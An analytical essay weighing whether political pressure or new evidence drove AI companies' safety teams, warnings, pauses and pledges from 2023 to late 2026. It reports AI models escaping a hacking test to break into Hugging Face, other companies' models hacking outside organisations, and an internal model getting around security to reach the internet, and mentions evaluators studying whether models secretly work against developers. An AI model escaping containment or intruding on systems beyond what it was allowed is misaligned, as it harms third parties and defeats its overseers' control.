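If outside pressure produced the warnings and safety teams of 2023, both should have shrunk when the pressure eased. The pressure eased, at least in Washington, when a new president took office in January 2025. It returned in the summer of 2026, after AI models had broken into other companies' computers. OpenAI closed its safety teams at times that fit this explanation badly, but Altman's public tone followed the political climate fairly closely.

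### When the pressure eased

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had been in force for almost 15 months. The revocation helps test whether outside pressure caused the companies' risk statements and safety teams, because it resulted from an election, not from new evidence that AI was safer.

Until then the American government had been working more closely with the companies. In August 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body set up to study advanced models. The institute and its British counterpart then tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. Studies of other industries suggest that inspectors get companies to do more real work than reporters do. By that standard, federal pressure on OpenAI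 was probably stronger in late 2024 than in most of 2023.

Only some of the pressure eased in 2025. Americans remained as worried about AI as they had been in August 2023, according to Pew's surveys. State legislatures kept writing rules, which led to a long argument in Washington over whether federal law should override them, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Governments kept holding summits, though the British had called theirs a safety summit and the French called their February 2025 meeting in Paris an "Action Summit". OpenAI prepared its progress report for the Paris meeting weeks after Trump revoked the order.

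The period from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 was therefore quiet mainly because the federal government no longer threatened to regulate frontier developers.

### The teams that OpenAI closed

| Team | When it closed | Federal pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | High |
| AGI Readiness | Late 2024 | High |
| Mission alignment | Early 2026 | Low |
| Preparedness | Late July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Rising fast |

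OpenAI closed Superalignment and folded the team into its wider research eight months before the change of government, while Biden's order was in force. In the same month, the company made new safety commitments at the Seoul summit. The causes seem to have been inside the company. Goldman and Kahn report that Leike wrote he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. Sutskever, who had left a few days earlier, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike gave only one side of the dispute, but the team had already lost Sutskever, its more powerful leader, and most of its promised compute, and neither loss had much to do with the government.

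Later that month, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board, with authority to delay a major release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. Outside pressure may have influenced this decision, since Leike's resignation had just brought the company a great deal of bad publicity and a new committee was a natural, visible response. A committee that can delay a release may prevent more harm than a research team that can't get chips, but it doesn't do alignment research.

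Later that year, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. Rosie Campbell testified at the Musk trial that she learned of the decision at the end of 2024, but the month is uncertain because her reported testimony misdated Superalignment's end. Either way, OpenAI closed the team before Trump took office, while the executive order still applied.

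Mission alignment is the only one of the four teams that closed in the quiet period. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it, the same day that Mira Murati and two important researchers announced their departures, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The timing suggests that Altman may have wanted to reassure the remaining staff. By early 2026 OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist, and he left the company a few months later. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, so it was barely a safety team. Its closure fits the pressure model, but seven people are a small loss for a company with thousands of employees.

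By a rough calculation, these dates give the pressure model little support. About 18 of the 41 months from July 2023 to November 2026 belong to the quiet period. If pressure made no difference, and OpenAI was equally likely to close a team in any month, the chance that exactly one of four closures would fall in the quiet period is 31%. If a closure was three times as likely in a quiet month as in any other month, that chance drops to about 7%. The dates therefore favour "no difference" by about four to one, or by about two to one if OpenAI is right that it never closed Preparedness.

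This is still weak evidence. There were only four closures, and OpenAI couldn't close Superalignment in 2025 because it had already closed it in 2024. The same quarrels and departures may also have caused more than one closure.

### Milder and graver warnings

The warnings changed more as the pressure model predicts, at least at OpenAI. In June 2025, five months after the revocation, Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", meaning that AI had begun the rapid improvement that would lead to superintelligence. He predicted that "We'll all get better stuff". Farrow and Marantz, whose article Zvi excerpts, point out that he still called alignment unsolved but compared the problem to algorithms that tempt people to keep scrolling on Instagram. Ten years earlier he had called the same technology probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

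Zvi thinks that Altman emphasised the risks when it helped him and played them down when it didn't. He also says that OpenAI quietly lobbied against bills whose provisions largely matched what Altman had asked for in public. Altman may instead have sincerely changed his mind, since by 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots without a catastrophe. But he wrote that superintelligence was approaching and that nobody had solved alignment, and a person who believed both in 2015 would have been more frightened in 2025.

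Amodei did the opposite in the same political climate. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published before that summer's attacks, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

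Federal pressure was low when Amodei wrote these warnings, so it can't explain them, but either his beliefs or his company's business interests can. Quartz read the January essay as partly "a positioning statement", in which the head of a frontier developer described the danger in the trillions of dollars at stake while his company competed for them. Anthropic had sold itself as the careful alternative since its founding, while Altman's company had a much larger general public to please. Each leader's tone in the quiet period suited his company, so it is hard to tell from it what he believed.

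Anthropic also weakened its most demanding promise in February 2026, a month after Amodei's essay. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's models were far more capable by then than when it made the pledge in 2023, so the pledge was much more likely to force a pause. No government was demanding that Anthropic keep it.

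The pressure model predicts that a company will drop a burdensome pledge when pressure falls. Competition, which had become fiercer at the same time, would lead to the same result. The belief model has more trouble explaining the decision, because Amodei gave up the pledge just after publishing a long warning. He could reply that a pause by one company would only let a less careful one take the lead. He would need to believe that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and he very probably does.

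### Why Preparedness lasted longer

OpenAI's Preparedness team lasted more than two years longer than its Superalignment team. OpenAI may have kept Preparedness because it had told governments about the team. In its report for the Paris summit, OpenAI described the team and its framework as part of its progress on its promises at Bletchley and Seoul, so closing the team would have embarrassed the company. But OpenAI had also listed Superalignment in its report to the Bletchley summit, and closed that team seven months later.

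Usefulness is a better explanation. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to test each frontier model before releasing it, and the company published test results in documents called system cards with several releases in 2024 and early 2025. A company that launches a new model every few months needs people to run the tests, even if its leaders don't worry about extinction. No launch needed Superalignment's research.

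Outside commitments and usefulness are connected, though. OpenAI wrote the framework in the months around the Bletchley summit, and the framework made the tests a normal step in releasing a product. By 2025 that routine alone could probably have kept the team going. OpenAI was still investing in the team during the quiet period. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

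In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. Wired reported the memo on 10 July, before the public knew of any attack by OpenAI's models, so the attack can't have prompted it.

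Five weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Senior people in other teams had taken over its subjects, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and Scandinaro would concentrate on AI that improves itself. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The company described the change as "streamlining", according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

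OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The list did not include persuasion, one of the four dangers in the 2023 framework. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin had repeated that story without asking OpenAI for comment and later regretted it. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), Constantin points out that the two sides largely agree about the arrangement but disagree about whether several specialists with one boss are still a team.

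On either account, OpenAI loosened a team for catastrophic risks within weeks of the worst safety incident in its history, while the incident dominated AI news. A company acting only for an audience would have waited, or would have enlarged the team and announced it. The planned sale of shares and the July merger explain the timing better.

OpenAI kept using the team's thresholds. On 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model had met the critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in the framework's 2025 version. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never put a model in that category before. Its decision to do so, which obliged it to add stronger safeguards and invited alarming headlines, is the best evidence that the framework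 was not just for show.

But OpenAI also controlled the rules. It had begun to rewrite the framework in August, as Astra approached the threshold, and had paused some training, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2023 version barred further development of a model that remained critical after safeguards. OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough, and it went ahead with Astra.

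Monitoring its models in the new way added about 20% to the compute OpenAI needed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By coincidence, OpenAI had promised the same figure to alignment research in 2023 and largely failed to deliver it. The monitoring was for models already in use, so the two uses of compute aren't the same. Still, OpenAI provided the compute after its own models had attacked somebody, which it had largely not done for a more distant danger.

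### The companies' own models in the news

Outside pressure returned because of things the models did. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They had escaped from a test of their hacking skills, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials and an unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists what followed:

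| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic reviews 141,000 test runs and finds that Claude hacked three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta says its Muse model got into another company during a security test, because of a "misconfiguration" |
| 18 September | Google says Gemini hacked three companies in May |
| 28 September | Transluce, a research group, reports that AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website; it doesn't firmly blame OpenAI |
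| 28 September | OpenAI stops the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns |

Google's disclosure came four months after the attacks and followed questions from the Wall Street Journal. Gemini had guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public code repository in the other two. Google may not have noticed the attacks in May. If it had, the press changed what the company said about a danger it already knew about. This is as close as the 2026 record comes to separating the effect of pressure from the effect of evidence, and it concerns a statement, not a team.

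The leaders' tone changed quickly. In September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which fits the capability model. OpenAI, whose chief executive had promised better stuff for everyone the year before, now warned about AI that improves itself without supervision. It wrote that AI "could become more dangerous, less aligned, and, on the whole, a danger to people", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In late October it reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* connected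 the change with scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI admitted that its models didn't yet fully behave that way.

### Pauses, transfers and outside assessors

Companies also made sacrifices that none of them had made in 2023. OpenAI paused some training in August, then delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its security and reached the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November until at least January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

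*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's revised policy of February wouldn't obviously have required the delay, since a company only a few months ahead might not count its lead as significant. Anthropic therefore dropped its pause pledge in a year of low outside pressure, then paused without it in a year of high pressure, which is roughly what the pressure model would predict.

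Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one had led to the decision. He had reason to reassure investors, because Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But he was probably telling the truth, because the head of a listed company can face lawsuits for a false statement about something this important. His denial covers only incidents at Anthropic, not the lawsuits, hearings and headlines that followed incidents at other companies.

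Over a few months, Anthropic also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that pre-train models, refine them through trial and error and run them for customers. It was transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Together these transfers were several times larger than Superalignment, which had about 25 people when it closed, and they took people from work that made Anthropic's models better. Anthropic perhaps gave up less than it seems, because a company that has postponed pre-training has less for its pre-training staff to do. It also didn't give the group a famous name or a four-year deadline, so the transfers are less suited to impressing the public than the announcements of 2023 were.

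Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, but Anthropic itself would try a wait of 14 days. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, so the difference may show how much Anthropic would sacrifice without a law. The law would also slow down competitors, so it is open to the same suspicion of regulatory capture that Altman met in 2023.

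Governments again asked companies for promises. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It was voluntary, like the commitments of July 2023, which four of the six had also signed. The accord provided for outside checks on a company's safety controls, whereas the 2023 commitments had mostly left such checks to the companies.

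OpenAI's response shows how much discretion such promises leave companies. On 12 September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would do so. Apollo would send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and would publish two reports. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding only because it was unfavourable.

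Critics thought this gave the groups much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

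Observers disagreed about whether pressure had produced the programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that politics had forced OpenAI to act. Its evidence was OpenAI's statement that the assessments "also support our commitments" under the accord. That is a claim of compliance, much like what Mądry told the Senate about Preparedness in 2023. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi wrote that nobody was forcing the company to do anything. He was more troubled that OpenAI had cited the accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge.

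California sued OpenAI at about the time of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. The lawsuit itself probably didn't cause the agreements, because OpenAI can't have negotiated them with four organisations in a few days. But the company may well have expected legal trouble after the summer, and outside assessors would be useful in court.

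Competition for staff gave companies another reason to improve. Amodei wrote that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He claimed that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi worried that candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic, misleading its rivals about what recruits want. Amodei was praising his own strategy, but his account fits Leike's remark that Superalignment helped keep researchers at OpenAI. This pressure doesn't depend on who is president, and it may be one reason safety work continued through 2025.

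### Why 2026 is not a clean repeat

The rise in pressure looks like a repeat of 2023, and the results seem to support the pressure model. Government threats returned, and graver warnings, pauses, staff transfers and a new White House agreement followed within five months. But the incidents that alarmed the public also gave the companies new information. An executive who had doubted that models would break out of a test learned in July that they would. Someone who cared only about preventing harm would have spent more on safety that autumn even if no newspaper had reported the attack.

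Suppose a company's safety effort changes by *a* × (change in pressure) + *b* × (change in evidence of danger). Pressure and evidence both rose in 2026. If each rose by 10 units and effort also rose by 10, any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including *a* = 1 with *b* = 0 and *a* = 0 with *b* = 1. To find *a* and *b* separately, an analyst needs a time when pressure and evidence moved by different amounts.

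The 2024 election provided a test of outside pressure's effect, since it lowered federal pressure without making AI any safer. In the following 18 months, Altman's tone softened, Anthropic dropped its pledge, and OpenAI closed a seven-person team. But OpenAI also hired a new leader for its Preparedness team, and Amodei wrote his longest warning. This suggests that pressure affected what companies said and promised more than whom they employed. The test is imperfect because models kept improving, which should have led leaders who feared AI to do more.

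The next few months may make it easier to tell the causes apart. Anthropic said it would postpone training again in January if its safeguards weren't ready, and a new Congress takes office that month amid growing calls for restrictions on AI. The pressure model predicts that the pauses and transfers will continue if there are no further attacks and legislators keep pressing. If a company slows down because of a problem that its own tests found and outsiders don't yet know about, that would be better evidence for belief or alarm as a cause than anything it did in the autumn of 2026.
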